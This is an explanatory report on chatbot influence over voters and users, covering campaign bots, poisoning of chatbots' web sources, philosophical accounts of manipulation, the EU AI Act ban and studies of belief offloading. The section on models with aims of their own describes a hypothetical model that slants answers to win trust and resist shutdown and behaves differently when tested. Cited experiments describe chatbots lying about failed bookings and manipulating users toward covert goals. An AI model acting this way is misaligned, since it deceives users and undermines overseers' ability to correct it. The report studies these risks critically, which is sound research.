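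Even if one conversation in five won a vote, as the strongest experimental results suggest, Vector's texts would have gained only about 7,000 votes across all its races. The true number is probably much lower, since people who reply to a campaign may already support it. But Vector says 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, and one woman told its agent a story about her parents' racism that she said she had never shared with anyone.

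Campaigns can also use these conversations to decide whom to contact next. Convos.ai, which supplies the technology, rates each voter's support from 0 to 100, and campaigns can read the full transcripts. Parsi's campaign says it tells people at the start that they are texting with a chatbot, but most states don't require this. Voters can share screenshots of their own conversations, but only the campaign and its suppliers can see whether the chatbot tells different voters different things.

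Candidates also try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race chatbots did not recognise. He had profiles of himself and his opponents added to Ballotpedia, an election website, so that chatbots could find the race. This presumably left voters better informed. But consultants now offer to improve what chatbots say about their clients, and advise clients to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training.

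Some candidates have neglected easy ways to influence what chatbots tell voters. During California's 2026 primary for governor, chatbots constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, yet only one of the four candidates tracked in Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) had submitted a statement. Chatbots that searched the web picked up breaking news within hours, so a campaign doesn't have to wait for a new model to be trained before it can affect their answers.

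Advertisers can pay the developer directly. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the chatbot says. Adverts inside the answers would be harder to notice. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots with no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled adverts woven into the replies. Participants struggled to spot the adverts and rated the replies with unlabelled adverts more highly, but called the practice manipulative once they knew about it.

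That experiment measured what people thought of the replies. The closest test of how adverts might affect people's choices is the earlier experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which AI advisers secretly promoted inferior options. Researchers could check whether a real chatbot favours its advertisers by comparing its recommendations before and after a company starts to pay, using similar companies that don't advertise as a control group.

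### People who publish text for chatbots to find

Anyone can publish web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspected that they were aimed at AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

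A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less disinformation. Across four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. NewsGuard had asked only about false claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true, so we would expect it to find a higher rate. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that chatbots mostly cite such sites when reliable sources have written little on the subject. If so, flooding the web with claims about the war in Ukraine achieves little, while a few pages about an obscure local election could have a large effect, good or bad.

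Advocacy groups can reach voters through chatbots without deception. In the Convovo study, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. Anyone can detect this influence if the chatbot shows its sources, though few users click on them.

A developer can also publish text that influences its rivals' chatbots. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its own model, with about 885,000 articles. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). We would need the total number of citations to know whether that is a lot. Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate".

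*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to compare the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. A chatbot that cites either could therefore pass on a slant that its developer did not choose.

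### Models with aims of their own

In every case so far, a person or organisation wanted the influence. Some AI researchers worry that a model could develop goals that nobody gave it, and influence its users in pursuit of those goals. In training, a model may learn a goal that happened to produce high scores instead of the one its developer intended. Many goals are easier to achieve if people trust the model and oppose shutting it down, so such a model might have a reason to encourage those attitudes. Its copies would all have the same tendencies, so they could each give a slightly slanted answer to a different user without needing to coordinate.

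There is no known case of a model steering a population. The closest evidence comes from simulations such as Williams and colleagues', but there the model manipulated users because training rewarded users' approval, not because it had a plan for society. Users' campaign to bring back GPT-4o is also weak evidence. A model trying to avoid replacement would want such a campaign, but people's fondness for a friendly chatbot explains it equally well.

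Such a model would also have difficulty carrying out a long plan. A chatbot normally begins each conversation with no record of what it has said to other people, and its developer can retrain or replace it. Sceptics can add that today's models do not reliably keep to one political position even when told to. These obstacles may weaken as chatbots gain longer memories and work for longer without supervision.

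A slight slant of this kind would be as hard to measure as one introduced by a developer, and there would be no written instruction to leak. Researchers would have to look for a slant that served the model across many unrelated subjects, such as AI regulation, rival models and its own reliability. They would then have to rule out simpler explanations, since the developer also benefits when its chatbot speaks well of itself. A model that could recognise a test might also answer more carefully during it, so the most useful evidence would come from ordinary conversations, which normally only the developer can see.

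## When does influence become manipulation?

If a developer secretly tells its chatbot to favour one side of a debate, many people would call that manipulation. Explaining why is harder, because the chatbot may say nothing false and its users remain free to disagree. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons she can assess, and from coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. They disagree about what else manipulation involves, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about chatbots.

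### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who knows that another person is trying to sway her can take that into account, for instance by asking what he stands to gain. She can't do this when the influence is hidden, so her decision is no longer fully her own.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In the first, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends put the finest ones in front of you. This is not manipulation, because you can see what they are doing. In the second, your friends know that you worry about your weight. When they hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober, which you agree is the better choice. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation,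 because you don't know that your friends planned it.

Guilt trips and nagging are the best counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. A man who tells his sister every day that she is breaking their mother's heart by moving abroad hides nothing, yet most people would call him manipulative. One could reply that his intention is still hidden, but a guilt trip can work even on someone who fully understands the intention behind it.

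The account may also count too much as manipulation. A newspaper editor might run a feature on alcohol in January because she hopes readers will drink less, and few of them would feel manipulated if they found out. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a related paper by Susser and colleagues, would probably not count this as manipulation, because it defines online manipulation as covert influence that also targets and exploits people's vulnerabilities.

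### Misdirected reasoning

People can be manipulated while still reasoning, although manipulation is often thought to bypass reason. The sister who gives in to a guilt trip is still thinking about what to do. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked as well as people imagine. The philosopher Robert Noggle therefore proposed that a manipulator misdirects someone's reasoning rather than bypassing it, by pushing her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they should be. Ideally, beliefs are true, desires are for things we have reason to want, and emotions suit the situation.

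Noggle, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, imagines a man called Irving who has failed to change Tonya's mind with honest reasons. He might exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty about hers, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Tonya still reasons in each case, but from a worse starting point. On Noggle's account, whether Irving is manipulating her depends on whether he thinks he is leading her away from how she should ideally think and feel, so a lie can be manipulation but an honest mistake is not.

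Cases in which someone ends up with better beliefs or makes a better choice are difficult for Noggle. The friends who shared the calorie articles gave you accurate information, and Susser and colleagues use that case against him. Or a surgeon might say that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate because patients are then more likely to agree to it. If the operation is the right choice, she has led her patient to a good decision, but partly by exploiting a quirk in how people respond to numbers. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation.

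### Carelessness about reasons

Michael Klenk's 2022 article *(Online) manipulation* argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. A manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her a reason for it. This explains why the nagging brother, who would have used any method that worked, is manipulative even though he is open about what he wants.

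However, many harmless people are careless in this sense. A job applicant wears a smart suit because he wants the interviewers to like him, and he doesn't mind that they learn nothing about his work from it. Klenk could accept that this is trivial manipulation, but then calling something manipulation would no longer show that there is anything wrong with it.

### Can a trained system intend to manipulate?

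Philosophers developed these accounts with people in mind. On Noggle's account, manipulation requires an agent to intentionally influence someone's attitudes, as Werner (2024) notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. It is unclear whether a chatbot has intentions. The people who trained it do, but they may not have intended it to behave as it does.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would improve its score in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what and looking for a path from the system's actions to its score that runs through the user's state of mind. Training on users' ratings has such a path, since an answer can influence how the user thinks and therefore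 how they rate it.

A system can have an incentive to influence people without intending to, because it may never learn to exploit that incentive, for example if its training was too short. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. A system can meet this definition without being conscious or morally responsible, and they stress that its intent doesn't excuse the developer.

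One practical substitute for intent is to test whether the system changes its method when the old one stops working. Suppose a chatbot compliments users before asking them to renew a subscription. Researchers could tell it that one user dislikes compliments. If it starts warning her that she will lose her saved work, the compliments were probably a means of getting her to renew. If it keeps complimenting her, they may just be a habit. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues described earlier, a model retrained without harmful conversations stopped lying about failed bookings and talked users out of their trips instead. This looks like another way to get the same approval, but training produced the change, so the model need not have planned it.

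The other two concepts, covertness and harm, are also hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but it is unclear what the user has to be unaware of. Most people know that companies train chatbots, but not how the training affected a particular answer. To judge harm, we have to compare the user with how she would have fared otherwise, and people with different politics will disagree about which changes in her opinions made her worse off.

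### Four cases

The table applies the three philosophical accounts to kinds of influence that came up earlier.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Misdirected reasoning | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly argues one side with many accurate claims | No | No, unless it deliberately misleads by omission | Yes, if the developer chose the arguments only because they work |
| Argues with many claims, some of them false | Yes, if someone concealed that they were false | Yes, if someone knew they were false | Yes, if nobody cared whether they were true |
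| Flatters users because training rewarded high ratings | Unclear, since users miss it but nobody set out to hide it | No, unless someone intended the effect | Yes, if the developer cared only about ratings |
| Follows a secret instruction to argue one side | Yes, even if every claim is true | Yes, if it relies on users wrongly thinking it neutral | Yes, if whoever wrote the instruction cared only about the result |

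The most surprising case is an accurate argument. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most effective training method selected whichever reply would shift the user's opinion furthest, whether or not it contained a good reason. Under Klenk's account, the reply could therefore be manipulation even if everything in it was true and the user knew that the chatbot was taking a side. This seems too harsh if the conversation left the user better informed. But the method is still troubling, because it would have selected threats if they had worked better.

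Whether the argument with false claims is manipulative depends on what the people prompting the model knew. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for facts, and the models became less accurate as a side effect. On Noggle's account, that is error rather than manipulation. A campaign that knew about the side effect and used the same prompt anyway would be careless in Klenk's sense.

The secret instruction can count as manipulation on both accounts, although they seem at first to disagree most sharply about it. Suppose the employee who writes it sincerely believes that immigration should fall, and allows only accurate arguments for that view. He isn't leading anyone towards a conclusion he thinks is false, but he is relying on users' false belief that the chatbot is even-handed, and that can be manipulative on Noggle's account too. If the chatbot told users which side it was on, neither account would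 give much reason to object.

### Can a slant manipulate if nobody intended it?

If a chatbot's slant comes from the mix of web pages it learned from, and is hidden from both users and the developer, the chatbot seems comparable to a badly calibrated thermometer, which misleads people but doesn't manipulate them. On Noggle's account, there is no manipulator in this case, and on Klenk's, nobody was indifferent to users' reasons.

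A chatbot's slant is closer to manipulation when training selected it because it won approval. A chatbot learns to flatter because users reward flattery, whereas a faulty thermometer's errors don't arise from pleasing people. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes a similar distinction between systems that manipulate by chance and those that do so in a systematic pattern to cause an outcome.

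Whether a chatbot's influence counts as manipulation can also change as its developer learns more. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that someone can manipulate without being aware of intending to, if they pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. By that standard, a developer that discovers a slant and keeps it because users like it could begin manipulating them at that point, even though the answers they read stay the same. The label is therefore a better guide to who is to blame than to how much influence a chatbot has, and an innocent slant could move more people than a deliberate one.

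### Experiments on hidden aims

Most persuasion experiments measure how much people's views change, not whether the means were fair. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tried to study manipulation directly. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for practical or personal advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Some participants got a neutral assistant. For others, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim and a changing list of manipulative tactics it could use, such as guilt, flattery and false scarcity. The aim was either harmful to the user, such as making them dependent on the chatbot, or good for them, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping.

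Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Those whose chatbot had a harmful aim had twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Twice the odds is less than twice the chance; if 30% of the comparison group had moved that way, about 46% of the harmful-aim group would have. Shen and colleagues don't say who was in the comparison group, so we can't tell whether the effect is relative to neutral advice, benevolent manipulation or both.

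They also report that beliefs changed by about 16 points on average, but this figure doesn't measure manipulation, because it includes people who had the neutral assistant and counts movement in either direction. Participants rated their beliefs straight after the conversation, and the researchers did not check whether the changes lasted.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using earlier methods for detecting manipulation or judging how ethical or persuasive a text is. Of the nine scores, only a general persuasiveness rating correlated with how far beliefs had changed, and only weakly (0.14). The manipulation scores might still predict movement towards the hidden aim, because this comparison counted belief change in either direction. People also find manipulation hard to judge. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a five-point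 scale and gave the same rating to only 35% of them.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

Google DeepMind has run a much larger set of experiments on its Gemini 3 Pro model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks about public policy, investments and health supplements, for which 10,101 people were recruited in Britain, the United States and India. The paper distinguishes harm in process, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from harm in outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

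Each participant either talked to one of two chatbots or read a set of cards. Both chatbots had a covert goal, such as getting the participant to favour a risky fund. The researchers told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone or make things up. The cards also favoured one side, so they were not a neutral baseline. Participants rated their views before and after, then made choices they believed were real, such as whether to give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

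An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot that had a covert goal but no such instruction. A model with a covert goal can therefore use these tactics without being asked to.

Telling a chatbot to manipulate people made surprisingly little difference on policy. Both chatbots did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition, with no detectable difference between the two chatbots. In the other subjects, the manipulative tactics sometimes seemed to help. The chatbot told to manipulate strengthened more people's views on investments than the other chatbot, and it reversed more people's preferences about supplements.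 The chatbot without that instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen preferences about supplements.

Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in policy conversations were less likely to end up agreeing with the chatbot when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to agree when it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear when a user is already resisting. The study also found many differences between countries, especially between India and the other two, so results from one country may not apply elsewhere.

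The results suggest that a hidden goal can matter more than the tactics. Sabour and colleagues' experiment on covert advisers suggests the same. Shen and colleagues note that a hidden incentive alone was nearly as effective in that experiment as explicit psychological strategies. This fits the idea of manipulation as hidden influence better than a checklist of tactics. It also means that a developer can't show that its chatbot is safe just by counting tactics such as guilt trips.

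Neither large study isolates manipulation from fair persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed her mind for good reasons. One way to separate the two is to reveal the chatbot's hidden aim and see whether people stand by their decisions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rate a chatbot's advice, learn of the chatbot's hidden incentive, then rate the advice again and say whether they still plan to act on it. If many abandoned their plans, this would suggest the secrecy mattered, although some might reject good advice just because they felt tricked.

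### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some AI manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

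The ban is therefore narrower than the philosophical accounts. It doesn't cover a secret instruction that changes people's opinions but none of their decisions, or manipulation that does them good. Under the European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, a system can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it to manipulate, for example because it learned to game human feedback. But the word itself seems to exclude flattery that a model learned from ratings, and courts could read it that strictly because the guidelines don't bind them.

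The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to choose. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale and duration, how easily it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. A chatbot that flattered a patient into stopping essential medicine could plausibly meet the test, but one that nudged her towards a slightly worse fitness tracker would not.

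### Could a small shift across millions of people break the law?

Whether the ban applies probably depends on how the harm is distributed among users, which an average doesn't show. Suppose 50 million Europeans use a chatbot that covertly promotes a ruinous loan, and one user in a thousand takes it out. The average effect is tiny, but 50,000 people suffer serious financial harm from a decision they would not otherwise have made. If the chatbot deceived them about the loan, the case for applying the ban is strong.

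If the same chatbot moved every user's opinion of a tax by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, it would hardly impair anyone's ability to decide, and few people would do anything differently. Akbulut and colleagues point out that slight harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. The Act covers harm to a group, and the guidelines treat scale as relevant, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's decisions.

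An election falls between these cases. A chatbot's covert slant might change one vote in 500, which could decide a close contest. Those voters may have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but it is unclear whether electing one lawful candidate instead of another is a significant harm, and to whom. A court might recognise harm more easily if the chatbot had told people the wrong polling date and they had missed the vote.

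Proof would also be difficult. A randomised experiment could show that a chatbot changed some people's votes, but not whose. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so studies like Google DeepMind's will always fall short of the legal threshold. A regulator would probably need the developer's records, such as its instructions to the model and comparisons between versions.

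Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under Article 5(1)(a), so the meaning of "appreciably" and "significant" remains untested.

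## Do chatbots weaken people's capacity to think for themselves?

A chatbot could weaken people's judgement without manipulating them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her pension, her headaches and her quarrel with her brother. The answers are honest and mostly good, and after a year she no longer tries to work such things out herself. Her beliefs may be more accurate than before, but she may have lost some epistemic autonomy, the capacity to form and revise beliefs through her own reasoning.

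People who think for themselves still have to rely on others. In *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker rejected the ideal of relying on nobody, because anyone who refused to take other people's word would know very little and couldn't even be sure of their own date of birth. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so we all depend on scientists, journalists and other experts.

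Jonathan Matheson argues in *Epistemic Autonomy* (2021), which he edited with Kirk Lougheed, that an autonomous person judges well when to rely on her own thinking and when to rely on other people's. A patient who takes a cardiologist's advice about her heart but not about her marriage meets this standard. To assess the autonomy of chatbot users, we should therefore ask mainly whether they have good reason to trust the answers and whether they would notice if that reason disappeared. We can't measure their autonomy by how often they consult chatbots.

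### When is it reasonable to take a chatbot's word?

Fricker thinks we can properly take a speaker's word if we recognise that the speaker is sincere, in a position to know and better placed than we are, and we aren't aware of serious testimony to the contrary. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out ourselves, the authority's belief should replace our own reasons, not just add to them. On her view, for example, a patient shouldn't average her cardiologist's diagnosis with her own hunch.

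On Zagzebski's view, someone could accept a chatbot's answer without weighing it and still be thinking well, if she has good grounds to treat the chatbot as an authority. Whether she does depends on the question. A leading chatbot can often explain a tax rule or a drug interaction better than she can. But it is a poor guide to whether her brother resents her, since it has only her account of him, and it has no special insight into what she ought to value.

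Even when a chatbot is well placed to answer a question, users may be unable to tell. We judge doctors by their qualifications and record, but a chatbot can write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, and its accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The idea of sincerity is also hard to apply to a machine. We can ask instead whether something other than accuracy, such as sycophancy or a hidden instruction, affects the answer, but users usually can't see this either.

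Fricker's condition about contrary testimony is too easy to meet, since a user may be unaware of disagreement only because the chatbot left it out. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, point out that a search engine lists sources that may disagree, while a chatbot typically gives a single answer and rarely indicates that it is open to dispute. They add that citations can make this worse, because users may assume the answer has already been checked.

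### Belief offloading

Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for relying on something outside ourselves to form, keep or revise a belief, whether or not we intend to. They distinguish it from storing a phone number in a phone, which saves us from remembering a fact but doesn't commit us to anything. It also differs from delegation, in which someone asks a chatbot to collect the arguments about a policy and then makes up her own mind.

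Under one proposed definition, a user offloads a belief to a chatbot only if the chatbot's answer helps cause the belief, the user reasons or acts on it, and the belief lasts and continues to guide her. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She shops there for months, until she and others see her as part of a "posh" group she never meant to join. If she had asked for good value and compared what the chatbot told her about Waitrose and the cheaper Aldi, she would have offloaded only the search.

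Guingrich and colleagues make several predictions that their paper does not test. They expect the effects to spread, because beliefs support one another. Someone who lets a chatbot decide which newspapers are reliable, for example, may then adopt many beliefs from those newspapers. They also expect users to become less able to explain why they believe things, to lose confidence in their own judgement, and to drift towards values they never chose, while feeling that their beliefs are their own.

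The three conditions also fit harmless cases. A pupil who learns from a teacher that smoking causes cancer, believes it all her life and never smokes meets the equivalent of all three. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a chatbot frames or generates, rather than passes on, a belief the user would not have reached alone, but good teachers do that too. A better test is whether the person would change her mind if given a good reason. Researchers could randomly assign people to learn about an issue from a chatbot or an article, then months later ask why they hold their views and show them contrary evidence.

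### Signs of it in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues conducted the largest study of how people hand their judgement to a chatbot, analysing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. They used a small model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest for three kinds of disempowerment potential. They also used the larger model to check for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message she had sent.

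| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Most common mechanism | Share of conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or presents invented information | Flattering agreement | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | Verdicts on people's character | None found |
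| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Complete scripts for the user to follow | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users.

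When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for those about health or society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. So the overall average is a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly asks about her marriage.

Users usually asked for the help Claude gave them. In some conversations, they had Claude write romantic messages word for word and advise how many hours to wait before sending them, then returned for the next instruction. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe something false mostly showed no regret, presumably because they still believed it.

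Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but unfolded over months. It may also reflect better models making fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

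As described earlier, users' approval of potentially disempowering conversations was above average, including when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or judgement. Users therefore seem to give conversations low ratings when they notice the harm, and to rate some harmful ones highly when they don't. The preference model in the test described earlier was closer to neutral, but it still sometimes chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

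These figures are rough. In a validation test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counts as close to "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The figures could also be too low, because the first filter missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations and users who came to harm may never have returned to say so.

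The study also covers the product of only one company, Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors, including Sharma. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, though the researchers published their instructions to the models so that other developers could repeat the analysis. The study doesn't compare chatbot users with people who asked someone else, and a friend might also declare a boyfriend toxic and dictate the message that ends the relationship.

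The study concerns what people believed, valued and did in particular situations, not their capacity to think. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deferring nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go. Their closest measure of capacity is a rating of dependence, whose severe cases include users asking whether to shower or eat first. Among users with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter had no working support from other people. We can't tell from a transcript whether the chatbot caused their difficulties or helped them to cope.

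### Do people check the answers?

Researchers can test whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes by planting wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven questions adapted from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation.

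In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those who could use it answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement.

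The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because many people would have answered wrongly anyway. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points across all the questions with a faulty chatbot, but participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. A better estimate of the effect is the fall in accuracy on the questions where they consulted it. If the chatbot made no difference on the other questions, that fall was 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points.

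It is less clear whether these people reasoned badly. They had no particular reason to expect sabotage, and it is often sensible to follow a source that is usually right. Even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time, they averaged about 51% correct with it and 46% without it. With these numbers, the chatbot would raise accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This threshold is low because the questions are designed to fool people, and it would be much higher on questions they could answer well alone.

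Participants' confidence is stronger evidence of a problem. Those with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall detectably as they received more wrong answers from it. People who defer reasonably should trust a source less when it performs worse, but these participants could not tell when the chatbot was wrong, and nobody informed them.

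In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the control group. But the payment and feedback also made people more accurate without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the paid group and about 12 in the control group, compared with a question answered alone. This comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one question alone, but it doesn't suggest that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. In everyday life, people seldom learn so quickly that an answer was wrong.

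Thinking for oneself also includes recognising when one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit ignorance when they had AI advice, even when it was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists cognitive surrender among the risks of presenting AI as humanlike. That link is plausible, but Shaw and Nave did not test it, because they did not vary how human their chatbot seemed.

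### Do people lose skills?

Accepting an unchecked answer may do no lasting damage, so researchers need to test people again without the AI to find out whether their abilities decline. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced how long students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The pattern varied with students' age and supervision. According to the paper, calculators did not have this effect because students still had to decide which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can take over the reasoning too.

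Ghosh and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing chatbots with other software. Spreadsheet users have to write their assumptions into formulas, and people reading a list of search results have to compare sources, but a chatbot combines these steps into one finished answer. Ghosh and colleagues expect people to lose the skill and motivation to do this work. Their evidence comes from other researchers' studies, and much of the case for a gradual, long-term decline is still a prediction.

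Professionals may be affected too. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. That AI was not a chatbot, but losing skills this way matters with chatbots too, because a doctor who can no longer find a tumour unaided is also less able to notice when the AI misses one.

### How chatbots could strengthen judgement

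Chatbots can help people think for themselves by giving them information they would otherwise lack. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, may learn from a chatbot what her lease means and what to ask her landlord. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, expect future AI systems to adapt their teaching to each learner and make specialised knowledge available to more people. They also warn that poorly designed systems could erode people's skills, and they present neither outcome as inevitable.

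Chatbots can also supply counterarguments at any hour and without the embarrassment of losing an argument to a colleague. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people became less convinced of conspiracy theories after a chatbot argued against them. If they were responding to good evidence, they were exercising their autonomy, even though a machine started the conversation. But the researchers had instructed that chatbot to disagree, and people who use chatbots to confirm what they think may never ask for the opposing case.

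Regular users often say that chatbots make them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an in-depth study of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked sustained use to feeling more in control of their lives. Several of the researchers work at Google. People who found chatbots unhelpful would probably not have become daily users. Shaw and Nave's participants also felt more confident even when half the advice was wrong. Feeling capable is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, though it may be a benefit in itself. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

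### One person's judgement and a society's

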